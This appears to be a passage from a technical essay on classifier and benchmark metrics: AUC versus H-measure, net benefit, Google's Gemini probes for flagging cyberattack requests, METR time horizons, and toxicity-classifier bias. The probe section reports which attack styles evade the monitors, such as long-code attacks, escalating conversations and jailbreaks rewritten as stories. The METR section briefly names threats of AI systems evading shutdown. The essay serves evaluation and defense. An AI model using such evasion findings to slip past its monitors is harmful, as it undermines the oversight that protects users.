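For detector A, a miss never counts as more than 3.5 false alarms, while for detector B, half the weight is on counting a miss as 9 false alarms. But how serious a missed attack is depends on the attack and the service, not on which detector missed it. Hand compares weighing errors differently for each detector to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

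### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every classifier. By default, these weights follow a Beta(2,2) distribution over c, which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. H is 1 minus the ratio of the classifier's average lowest loss to the loss of a classifier that only guesses, so it runs from 0 to 1. Unlike the AUC, it depends on the base rate.

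AUC and H can rank models differently. Hand compared two models on a small set of bank customers, one based on age, family and phone ownership and the other on housing costs and debts. The second had the higher AUC (0.591 against 0.567) but the lower H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are barely better than guessing, so the example proves only that a reversal can occur.

Hand admits that the default weights are arbitrary, and advises researchers who know more about their costs to use their own weights and report the default H as well. The default weights are poorly suited to rare harms. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, neither A nor B is worth running unless a miss costs at least about 17 times as much as a false alarm, and the default, Beta(2,2), puts less than 1% of its weight on ratios that high.

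If one detector dominates another, its lowest loss is no higher than the other's for every c, so any fixed set of weights gives the same order as the AUC. The choice of weights can change the order only when their ROC curves cross. Hand expects crossings to be common because developers usually compare similar classifiers, and he cites a study by Provost and colleagues in which one classifier dominated the rest on only one of ten datasets.

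### The reply: thresholds that are not optimal

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject its assumption that the operator always uses the best threshold for the costs. They consider this too optimistic, because some users have never heard of ROC curves and a threshold that was best on validation data may not be best on new data.

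They instead draw c at random, with all values equally likely, and choose the threshold separately by picking a random case and using its score. This rule is the same for every detector. On balanced data it gives

expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4

so a higher AUC again means a lower loss, this time without costs that vary by detector. The added 1/4 is the price of careless thresholds, and even a perfect detector pays it. Flach and colleagues also show that H is a variant of an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and see no better justification for Hand's weights than for uniform ones. Nobody in this dispute questions the AUC as the probability that a random harmful case outscores a random benign one.

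In an article on when the AUC is a suitable measure, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) replied that using a random case's score as the threshold amounts to flagging a random share of all cases, with every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. They agreed that the AUC is coherent for an operator who will flag a fixed share of cases but doesn't yet know what share. Medical screening and fraud detection can work this way when staff have time to investigate only a limited number of cases. In *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), they had already called the AUC incoherent only for decisions that depend solely on a case's own score and the threshold. Flach (2014) also based the defence of the AUC on thresholds set by the share of cases flagged.

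Whether all shares are ever equally likely is still in dispute. Hand and Anagnostopoulos think they seldom are. For example, if a monitoring team's reviewers can read at most 1% of conversations, 99% of the weight in the AUC falls on workloads the team could never handle.

The AUC is still reasonable when the threshold could fall almost anywhere, as when a developer compares early designs or a benchmark serves many operators with different needs. It is also adequate when one detector dominates. Once an operator knows more, a better measure is usually available. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend choosing thresholds by whatever method fits the available information about costs and base rates, then comparing expected losses. For an operator who knows only a plausible range of cost ratios, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) adapts the Brier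 score and log loss, two standard measures of probability forecasts, to average over only that range.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers have a simpler method for an operator who can name a cost ratio. Vickers and Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to judge whether a prediction model would improve doctors' decisions. It uses a quantity called net benefit, for which *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives a formula that reads, in the terms used here:

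net benefit = TPR × p − FPR × (1 − p) × w

The weight w is the loss from a false alarm divided by the benefit of catching a harmful case. An operator can calculate it from the threshold probability, which is the lowest probability of harm at which they would want an alarm. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the relationship. Acting on a case with probability r of harm is worthwhile if r times the benefit exceeds (1 − r) times the loss from a false alarm. The two are equal at the threshold, so w equals the odds r/(1 − r) there. An operator who thinks a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm should act when the probability of harm is at least 5%.

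Net benefit counts harmful cases caught, minus false alarms converted into the same unit. A monitor that never raises an alarm has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means that the operator would do better with no monitor. For A and B at a 1% FPR, with 1 harmful request in 1,000, the net benefit per million requests is:

| A miss is as bad as | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | −399 | −799 |
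| 30 false alarms | +267 | −133 |
| 100 false alarms | +500 | +100 |

Using A is better than flagging nothing when a miss is more than about 17 times as bad as a false alarm. For B, a miss must be more than about 50 times as bad. These ratios are the number of false alarms per correct alarm, 9,990/600 for A and 9,990/200 for B. They depend on the base rate. If 1 request in 100 were harmful, they would be 1.65 for A and 4.95 for B.

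A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of reasonable threshold probabilities, alongside the results of flagging everything and flagging nothing. If one detector's curve is highest over the whole range, the operator can choose it without settling on an exact cost ratio. If the curves cross within the range, the operator has to estimate the ratio more precisely.

Net benefit can also settle comparisons when other measures conflict. The article *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict prostate cancer on biopsy. One had the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61), but its predicted probabilities were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can't tell from this which model leads to better decisions, because neither AUC nor the accuracy of the probabilities accounts for the consequences of those decisions.

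### Nine test sets for one probe

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had to choose error costs for a real service. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The researchers compared their own probes with three Gemini models that were prompted to classify the same requests and cost over 10,000 times as much to run.

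Four of the nine test sets contain benign inputs. One consists of short, ordinary coding prompts, and another combines such prompts with whole code repositories, so its inputs average more than 900,000 tokens. The other two contain inputs that resemble attacks. One has short security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, and the other has synthetic conversations about security that never turn malicious.

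The five attack sets contain short requests selected by security experts, requests placed in or around long code, conversations that begin innocently and escalate, short attacks altered with known jailbreak methods, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as stories. For the last set, the researchers checked that the model's response to the rewritten request was still harmful.

Kramár and colleagues combine the results by taking a weighted average of the error rates. The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses, and 2 for false alarms on benign security questions. The researchers want almost no false alarms on ordinary traffic but accept occasional ones on security questions.

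These weights apply to error rates, and benign requests vastly outnumber attacks, so weighting the FPR ten times as heavily as the FNR doesn't mean that Google considers a false alarm ten times as bad as a miss. Under the expected-cost formula, the weights imply that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and about 1,000 times as bad if only 1 in 10,000 is.

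The table shows two of the prompted models and three of the probes. The attention probe averages over the whole input, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as important. The MultiMax probe takes the highest-scoring token for each of its components. The selected probe, which the researchers used in further experiments, computes a weighted average for every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

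| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe | Attention probe | MultiMax probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms (FPR)** | | | | | |
| Ordinary prompts | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Ordinary long inputs | 0.7% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Security questions | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Security conversations | 19.7% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 3.3% | 70.5% |
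| **Misses (FNR)** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| Long attacks | 6.1% | 13.4% | 3.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Escalating conversations | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 2.7% |
| Known jailbreaks | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 3.9% |
| **Weighted error** | 2.04% | 2.21% | 2.64% | 3.53% | 21.93% |

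No method performs best on all nine sets. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error of the 16 methods in the full comparison, but it isn't the best on any single set.

The attention probe never raises a false alarm on long inputs, but it misses 88% of long attacks. In a separate test on public datasets with the smaller model Gemma 2 9B, where training and test data came from the same sources, the same design performed as well as the best probes, with a median AUC of 0.983. A developer who relied on that test would not have known about the failure on long attacks. Training an attention probe on long inputs reduced its misses on long attacks to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

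### Flash and Pro

Gemini 2.5 Pro has fewer false alarms than Flash on all four benign sets but more misses on all five attack sets, so which is better depends on how much each type of error matters. Pro's unweighted mean false positive rate (FPR) is 3.6 percentage points lower than Flash's (5.1% vs. 8.7%), and its unweighted mean false negative rate (FNR) is 7.5 points higher (19.0% vs. 11.5%). Pro is therefore better if the mean FPR counts more than about 2.05 times as much as the mean FNR.

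The published weights count false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses, yet Flash still has the lower weighted error. Most of Pro's advantage comes from the two security sets, which have the smallest weight. On ordinary short prompts, the two models differ by about 0.1 points. An operator whose customers are mainly security professionals might weight false alarms about security much more heavily, which would favour Pro.

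Pro's lead on security conversations is also based on little data. The published rates for that set are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests it contains only 61 conversations. If so, Pro flagged 8 of them and Flash flagged 12.

### The probe with the fewest misses

The MultiMax probe has the lowest mean false negative rate (3.2%) of the 16 methods but the second-highest weighted error. It flags 44% of ordinary long inputs, which would make it unusable for a developer who gives Gemini a large codebase.

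The threshold is part of the cause. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold by minimising the weighted error on validation data. According to their list of datasets, that data contained only short ordinary prompts and short attacks, so the procedure could not show whether a threshold was too low for long inputs. A probe that takes the highest score across 900,000 tokens also has many chances to produce a high score by accident, as does a monitor that checks every step of an agent's task.

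With a stricter threshold, chosen by giving misses a weight of 1 instead of 5, this type of probe flagged 3.8% of ordinary long inputs instead of 44%, but its mean FNR rose from 3.2% to 18.7%. The 44% rate therefore reflects a poorly chosen threshold as well as the design of the probe.

### How other weights change the order

The weight of 1 for misses was the researchers' original choice. They raised it to 5 because the first version appeared to produce few false alarms but extremely high miss rates. They also tried fixed limits on the FPR, but found them confusing because the results changed abruptly at the limit. An appendix gives the results with the original weight for 15 of the methods:

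| Method | Weighted error, misses weighted 5 (rank of 15) | Weighted error, misses weighted 1 (rank of 15) | Mean FNR, misses weighted 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% (1) | 1.32% (8) | 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% (2) | 0.94% (4) | 19.0% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% (5) | 0.88% (2) | 28.7% |
| Selected probe, larger version | 2.74% (6) | 0.87% (1) | 29.9% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% (8) | 0.94% (3) | 44.2% |
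| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% (9) | 1.78% (10) | 29.3% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% (12) | 1.63% (9) | 79.1% |

When the weights change, Flash falls from first place to eighth, and Pro overtakes it. The prompted models return a decision with no adjustable threshold, so their error rates are the same under both sets of weights, and their scores change only because the errors are weighted differently.

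A lower weight on misses changes the probes' results both directly and by leading to stricter thresholds. The selected probe moves up to second place while its mean FNR rises from 16.5% to 28.7%. The attention probe reaches third place even though it now misses 92% of long attacks.

Two of the paper's 13 probes came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. The search tried to minimise the largest of several weighted error rates, using a third set of weights: 200 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 4 for misses. Kramár and colleagues had run it before they settled on their final metric. Such a search optimises for the weights it is given, so the choice of weights can influence a detector's design as well as its rank.

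### The leading probes are too close to rank

Differences in weighted error between the best methods are also small compared with the uncertainty. The researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error. They used a bootstrap to estimate how often one design would beat another if they repeated the whole procedure. The selected probe beat the final AlphaEvolve probe 51% of the time and a variant of itself with MultiMax scoring 48% of the time, both close to chance. It beat the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time, so the data separate the leading group from the older designs.

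The variant had a lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.50% compared with 2.64%) but much wider error bars, so the researchers chose the more predictable probe. They write that the variant outperforms all the language models, but in their table its error is higher than that of Flash (2.04%) and Pro (2.21%).

Comparisons between probes and prompted models are even harder to interpret, because the error bars for probes reflect only variation from the random starting points, while those for prompted models reflect only the limited size of the test sets.

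The weighted error also leaves out the cost of running a detector, and low cost is the main reason to use a probe. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a combination with two thresholds. The probe clears inputs below the lower threshold and flags inputs above the upper one, and Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, which would mean sending Flash no more than about 2% of inputs. The error bars are wide here too. Combining the probe with Flash gave better results than combining it with Pro at every level of spending, but the researchers measured this with misses weighted 5. The result might be different with the lower weight, under which Pro alone beats Flash alone.

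### A weighted error is also one number

A critic could object that the weighted error has the same fault as the AUC, because it reduces nine results to one number. The simple linear probe supports this objection. When misses are weighted 1, its error is only 1.63%, lower than Flash Lite's, but it misses 79% of attacks on average and all of the long ones.

The argument for the weighted error is that its weights are visible and the same for every method, as Hand requires. A reader who thinks false alarms on security questions deserve more weight can use the published rates to see what would change. The AUC implies weights that depend on each detector's scores, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot inspect or change them.

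Weights need a justification even when they are visible. Kramár and colleagues explain why they moved from 1 to 5, but not why 5 is better than 3 or 10, and Flash and Pro swap ranks somewhere between 1 and 5. Readers could check the weights against an estimate of how many requests are attacks and a stated ratio of error costs, if the paper gave both.

Readers who assign different costs to errors can fully recalculate the results only for the prompted models. A probe's published rates apply at a threshold that suits the original cost weights, and these readers would choose another threshold. To find out how the probe would perform there, they would need its ROC curve on each of the nine test sets.

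## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

Evaluators also use single numbers to compare how capable AI agents are. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the best-known one, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR expects it to complete half of the time, measured by how long skilled people need for the task.

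METR also publishes horizons at 80% success, and models can rank differently at 80% than at 50%. The chosen success rate works as a threshold on the model's reliability. Unlike the alarm thresholds in the previous sections, it involves no benign cases or false positives.

### How METR measures a horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. For most tasks, METR hires professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For the rest it relies mostly on estimates. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula, which can be written as

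chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by 2^β, so a model with a low β loses reliability slowly as tasks get longer.

At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, which gives

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. A METR researcher, replying to the critical reanalysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, wrote that the 80% figure was at first an afterthought.

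*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent works alone, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. An agent with a 50% success rate across a set of tasks may still succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

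### The reversal of late 2025

In November 2025, METR published results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. Those for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed in December.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min |

Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had published, but its 80% horizon was shorter than Codex-Max's. METR attributed this to a flatter success curve, since Opus did comparatively well on longer tasks. It succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take people 2 to 4 hours, but on about half of those that take 4 to 16 hours. A logistic curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so the curve fitted to these results has a shallow slope.

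Rearranging the formula for the 80% horizon gives each model's slope:

β = ln 4 / ln(50% horizon / 80% horizon)

β of Opus 4.5 = 1.386 / ln(289/27) = 1.386 / 2.371 ≈ 0.585

β of Codex-Max = 1.386 / ln(162/32) = 1.386 / 1.622 ≈ 0.855

Doubling the length of a task therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5 for Opus and 1.8 for Codex-Max. The curves cross at the length t where both models have the same odds:

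ln t = (0.855 × ln 162 − 0.585 × ln 289) / (0.855 − 0.585) ≈ 3.83

By this calculation, both models succeed about 75% of the time on a task of about 46 minutes. Codex-Max has the longer horizon at any success level above that, and Opus at any level below it.

The published horizons are rounded to whole minutes, and rounding the 80% horizons affects where the crossing falls. If the unrounded values were 26.5 and 32.5 minutes, the crossing would be at 49 minutes, and if they were 27.5 and 31.5, it would be at 43. The success rate at the crossing would stay between 74% and 75%. METR later listed Codex-Max's 50% horizon on the same tasks as 173 minutes instead of 162, which puts the crossing at 49 minutes and a 74% success rate.

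The fitted curves also show how large each lead is:

| Task length | Opus 4.5 succeeds | Codex-Max succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 min | 88% | 92% |
| 32 min | 78% | 80% |
| 46 min | 75% | 75% |
| 2 h 42 min | 58% | 50% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 38% |
| 8 h | 43% | 28% |

Codex-Max's success rate is only about 2 percentage points higher than Opus's on half-hour tasks, while Opus's is 14 points higher on eight-hour tasks. The horizons exaggerate the difference on half-hour tasks, because on a flat curve a small change in success rate corresponds to a large change in task length.

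### Is the lead at 80% more than noise?

METR gave Codex-Max's 80% horizon a 95% confidence interval of 9 to 80 minutes, which includes Opus's estimate of 27 minutes. The 50% horizons are also uncertain, with intervals of 75 to 350 minutes for Codex-Max and 110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus.

Two models can differ in ability even if their intervals overlap. Much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and both models attempt the same ones. When METR removed seven faulty tasks, Codex-Max's 50% horizon rose 28%, from 2 h 42 min to 3 h 28 min, and GPT-5's rose by about as much. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, a defender of the measure used this point to argue that differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals. But METR computes each model's interval separately. To test the reversal, an evaluator would need a paired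 interval for the ratio of the two 80% horizons, like those in the section on agent alarms.

The data are probably too few to establish a lead this small. An evaluator comparing the models only on half-hour tasks would need about 3,000 independent tasks, without pairing, to separate 80% from 78%. METR's suite had 170 tasks of all lengths at the time. The logistic fit pools information from all of them, but this makes the 80% horizon depend on tasks much shorter or longer than half an hour. *How to game the METR plot* illustrates this with an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on almost 60% of tasks that took one to two hours. METR's fit still gave it a 50% horizon of only 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks that took two to four hours. According to the critique, only 14 tasks took one to four hours.

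The software that runs the agents can also change a model's time horizon. When METR switched from its own system to one from the UK AI Security Institute and reran the same tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of Opus 4.5 fell from 289 to 270. Both changes are within the confidence intervals, but Sonnet 4.5's is proportionally larger than the gap between 27 and 32 minutes.

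### The order on the new task suite

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with an interval of 170 to 729. METR added Codex-Max to the new results on 3 February. The table gives METR's figures for both models and several later ones:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
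|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3 h 57 min | 41 min | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min | 7.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 h 50 min | 1 h 30 min | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 h 42 min | 54 min | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

The reversal between Opus 4.5 and Codex-Max has disappeared. Opus leads clearly at 50%, and the two are effectively tied at 80%, where their horizons differ by a minute. By the same calculation as before, their curves now cross at about 35 minutes and 82% success, just above the 80% level that METR reports. The figure of 5 h 20 min also predates a correction that METR made in March, so a one-minute difference at 80% means little.

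A larger reversal has since appeared between Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At 50%, Opus's horizon is twice as long as Gemini's, but at 80% Gemini's is 20 minutes longer. Their fitted curves cross at tasks of about 2 h 8 min, where both models have a predicted success rate of about 74%. Mythos Preview has the longest horizon at both 50% and 80%. Because the curves are logistic, it also ranks first at every level in between.

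### How failures on easy tasks change both horizons

The fitting method may explain much of Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead at 80%. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models sometimes fail them. Each such failure counts heavily against a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter. This lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR tested the effect by changing the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours, which is longer than Gemini's 1 h 30 min. (Gemini's might also rise if its data were changed in the same way.)

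Failures on easy tasks matter to users who need reliability, but they don't show how often the model succeeds on tasks of about an hour. Many readers would take an 80% horizon of 70 minutes as a measure of that success rate.

A mistake in METR's own fit had a similar effect until March 2026. The fit penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. This inflated recent models' 50% horizons and generally lowered 80% horizons. When METR corrected the mistake, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

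METR also tried a version in which all models share one slope. The 80% horizon is then the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so no reversal is possible. METR compared the versions by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared-slope version predicted best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The models' slopes may still differ, but this result means that a reversal between the two horizons needs support from the success rates themselves, for example on a large set of one-hour tasks.

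METR's results with a shared slope imply time horizons for Opus 4.6 of about 8 h 20 min at 50% success and 1 h 36 min at 80%, compared with 12 hours and 1 h 10 min in the standard fit. The model's lead at 50% also depends partly on a few tasks. Its 50% horizon falls to 7 h 11 min without the tasks whose text is public, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public AI research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

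### Estimates above 16 hours

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so there is little evidence for fitting the curve at the long end. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones tend to be too high, which probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

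The same noise tends to lower 80% horizons. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, 3 h 6 min, is at least well within the range of task lengths, although METR reads it from a curve that the long tasks also influence. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the main researchers behind the original paper, says that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

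### Which decisions need which level

A 50% horizon can be too strict a measure of danger. If someone can easily repeat an attack and recognise a success, one success in several attempts may be enough. If each attempt has an independent 28% chance of success, at least one of five attempts will succeed about 81% of the time. GPT-5's results suggest that this calculation should not be applied too widely, because retrying does not help on tasks that a model always fails.

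For such threats, an evaluator might want a 20% horizon. On the original late-2025 curves, it would be about 52 hours for Opus 4.5 and 14 hours for Codex-Max. The Opus 4.5 figure is an extrapolation far beyond the longest task in the suite, but it shows how much more a flat slope matters at low success levels.

Other dangerous activities require reliability. An agent hiding from the police or fraud investigators, for example, cannot simply try again after a mistake. In its report on Codex-Max, METR considered two threats, that AI systems could speed up AI research more than tenfold and that they could acquire resources and evade shutdown without human help. METR projected an upper bound of 13 h 25 min for the 50% horizon of OpenAI's models by April 2026, and expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long unless reliability improved greatly. It used both horizons, together with evidence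 that agents do worse in practice than on benchmarks, to argue that the risk from these two threats was low. Of the OpenAI models in the table, those released by April 2026 had 50% horizons of about six and a half hours or less.

Delegated work usually needs a high success rate too. If a project needs ten tasks to succeed, and an agent has an independent 80% chance on each, it completes the project only about 11% of the time. The required rate is lower if someone can check the results quickly. But METR notes that reviewing and correcting code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. In its earlier study, experienced developers gained little or no productivity from AI tools, even on short tasks, when 50% horizons were already about an hour.

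### Criticism of the 50% level, and METR's reasons

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and unrealistic, and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample of people. Both problems would affect a horizon at any success level. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work and that agents do worse on messier ones.

Some critics object to any fixed success level, because people also fail more often on longer tasks. They would instead compare a model's success rate with people's at each task length. By that comparison, GPT-5 was at least as reliable as METR's human testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours, roughly twice its 50% horizon. METR replies that the testers' incentives were too weak for their success rate to serve as a standard.

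Time horizons at much higher success levels are hard to measure. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could change the result. The late-2025 curves would give 99% horizons of about 7 seconds for Opus 4.5 and 45 seconds for Codex-Max, a sixfold difference that depends almost entirely on the fitted slopes. METR also says that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice between them matters less for measuring progress over time than for comparing two models.

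*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* distinguishes two meanings of "80% success": success on a task of average difficulty for its length, and success on a random task of that length. Both give the same horizon at 50%, but at 80% unusually hard tasks shorten the horizon under the second meaning. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives an 80% horizon of 21 minutes under the first meaning and 0.8 minutes under the second. METR's original estimate was 15 minutes. METR researchers replied that their method is closer to the second meaning. A statistician who works with METR, using a different statistical model and the second meaning, obtained 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models.

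## Toxicity classifiers and identity groups

Toxicity classifiers score comments by how rude, disrespectful or unreasonable they are, and websites use the scores to decide what to hide or send to a moderator. A classifier's average performance over all comments can combine groups of people for whom it works very differently, just as an average over tasks can combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. One of the best-known classifiers is the Perspective API from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Its first version gave high scores to many harmless comments that contained words such as "gay" or "transgender".

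### Why harmless comments scored high

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced such errors to imbalanced training data. Abusive comments often name the groups they attack, so a classifier can reduce its training error by learning to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity.

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released 1.8 million comments with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. Human raters called 8.0% of all the comments toxic, but 13.7% of those that mention women, 21.3% of those that mention transgender people and 28.4% of those that mention gay or lesbian people.

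The labels can also be wrong. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the probable dialect. If the test labels contain the same mistake, an evaluation will count the false alarms as correct.

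### Three AUCs for each group

Borkan and colleagues, who worked at Jigsaw, wanted a measure of this bias that didn't depend on a threshold. They split the test comments into those that mention a given identity, the subgroup, and all the others, the background. They then computed three AUCs for each identity:

- The subgroup AUC compares toxic and benign comments within the subgroup. If it is low, the classifier cannot tell them apart.
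- The BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments from the background with benign ones from the subgroup. If it is low, harmless comments about the group often score higher than abuse of other people.
- The BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares benign comments from the background with toxic ones from the subgroup. If it is low, abuse of the group often scores lower than harmless comments about other things.

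They used simulated scores to show how the three measures respond to different faults:

| Fault in the subgroup's scores | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC | Errors at a threshold that suits the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All much too high | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | False alarms |
| All much too low | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.77 | Misses |
| Toxic and benign overlap | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Both |

In the first two rows, an evaluator who computed the AUC separately for each group would get a perfect score for each. Adding the same amount to every score in one group doesn't change the order within that group, so the fault appears only when scores are compared between groups.

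The first version of Perspective had the fault in the first row. Borkan and colleagues tested it, and a later version, on 77,000 sentences built from templates with 50 identity terms, half of them toxic:

| Term | Subgroup AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 1 | BPSN AUC, version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
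| transgender | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

More than half the time, version 1 of the classifier gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without the word. But among sentences containing the word, it separated toxic from harmless ones almost perfectly.

Jigsaw reduced the problem by training on additional harmless comments that mention the affected groups. Most of the added comments were short, and scores on real comments improved mainly for short ones. Scores did not improve for groups for which Jigsaw had added no such data, including Black and Asian people.

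Some bias also remained where the BPSN AUC had risen. With version 6, harmless sentences containing "homosexual" still scored higher than harmless sentences without it in about 95% of pairs. The sentences containing the word now usually scored below toxic sentences, so a well-placed threshold could separate the two, but a higher or lower one might not. Borkan and colleagues warn that their measures do not guarantee the same results at every threshold.

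### The Jigsaw competition score

In 2019, Jigsaw ran a public competition on the data science site Kaggle to reduce this bias. More than 3,000 teams entered, according to Jigsaw's slides for a Data Council talk. To rank them, the organisers combined the three measures with the overall AUC:

score = ¼ × (overall AUC + M(subgroup AUCs) + M(BPSN AUCs) + M(BNSP AUCs))

Here M is a power mean over nine identity groups. The grading code in mlebench, a set of past Kaggle competitions that OpenAI uses to test AI agents, sets the power at −5:

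M = ((m₁⁻⁵ + m₂⁻⁵ + … + m₉⁻⁵) / 9)^(−1/5)

A negative power makes low values count more. If eight groups have an AUC of 0.95 and one has 0.60, the ordinary mean is 0.91, but M is 0.83. A small improvement for the worst group raises M about 16 times as much as the same improvement for any other group, since (0.95/0.60)⁶ ≈ 16.

M can still be higher than the lowest group's score, so a reader who sees 0.83 cannot tell that one group is at 0.60. The final score also combines false alarms and misses. *HateXplain* (2020), a hate-speech dataset, adopted the three power means but reports them separately, which at least shows which kind of error is lowering the score.

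### A detector that wins in both groups and loses overall

A small invented example shows how the ranking of two detectors can change when an evaluator pools the groups. Detectors C and D each score eight comments, and the scores are simply ranks from 1 to 8:

| Detector | Group 1, benign | Group 1, toxic | Group 2, benign | Group 2, toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
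| D | 1, 4 | 3, 7 | 2, 6 | 5, 8 |

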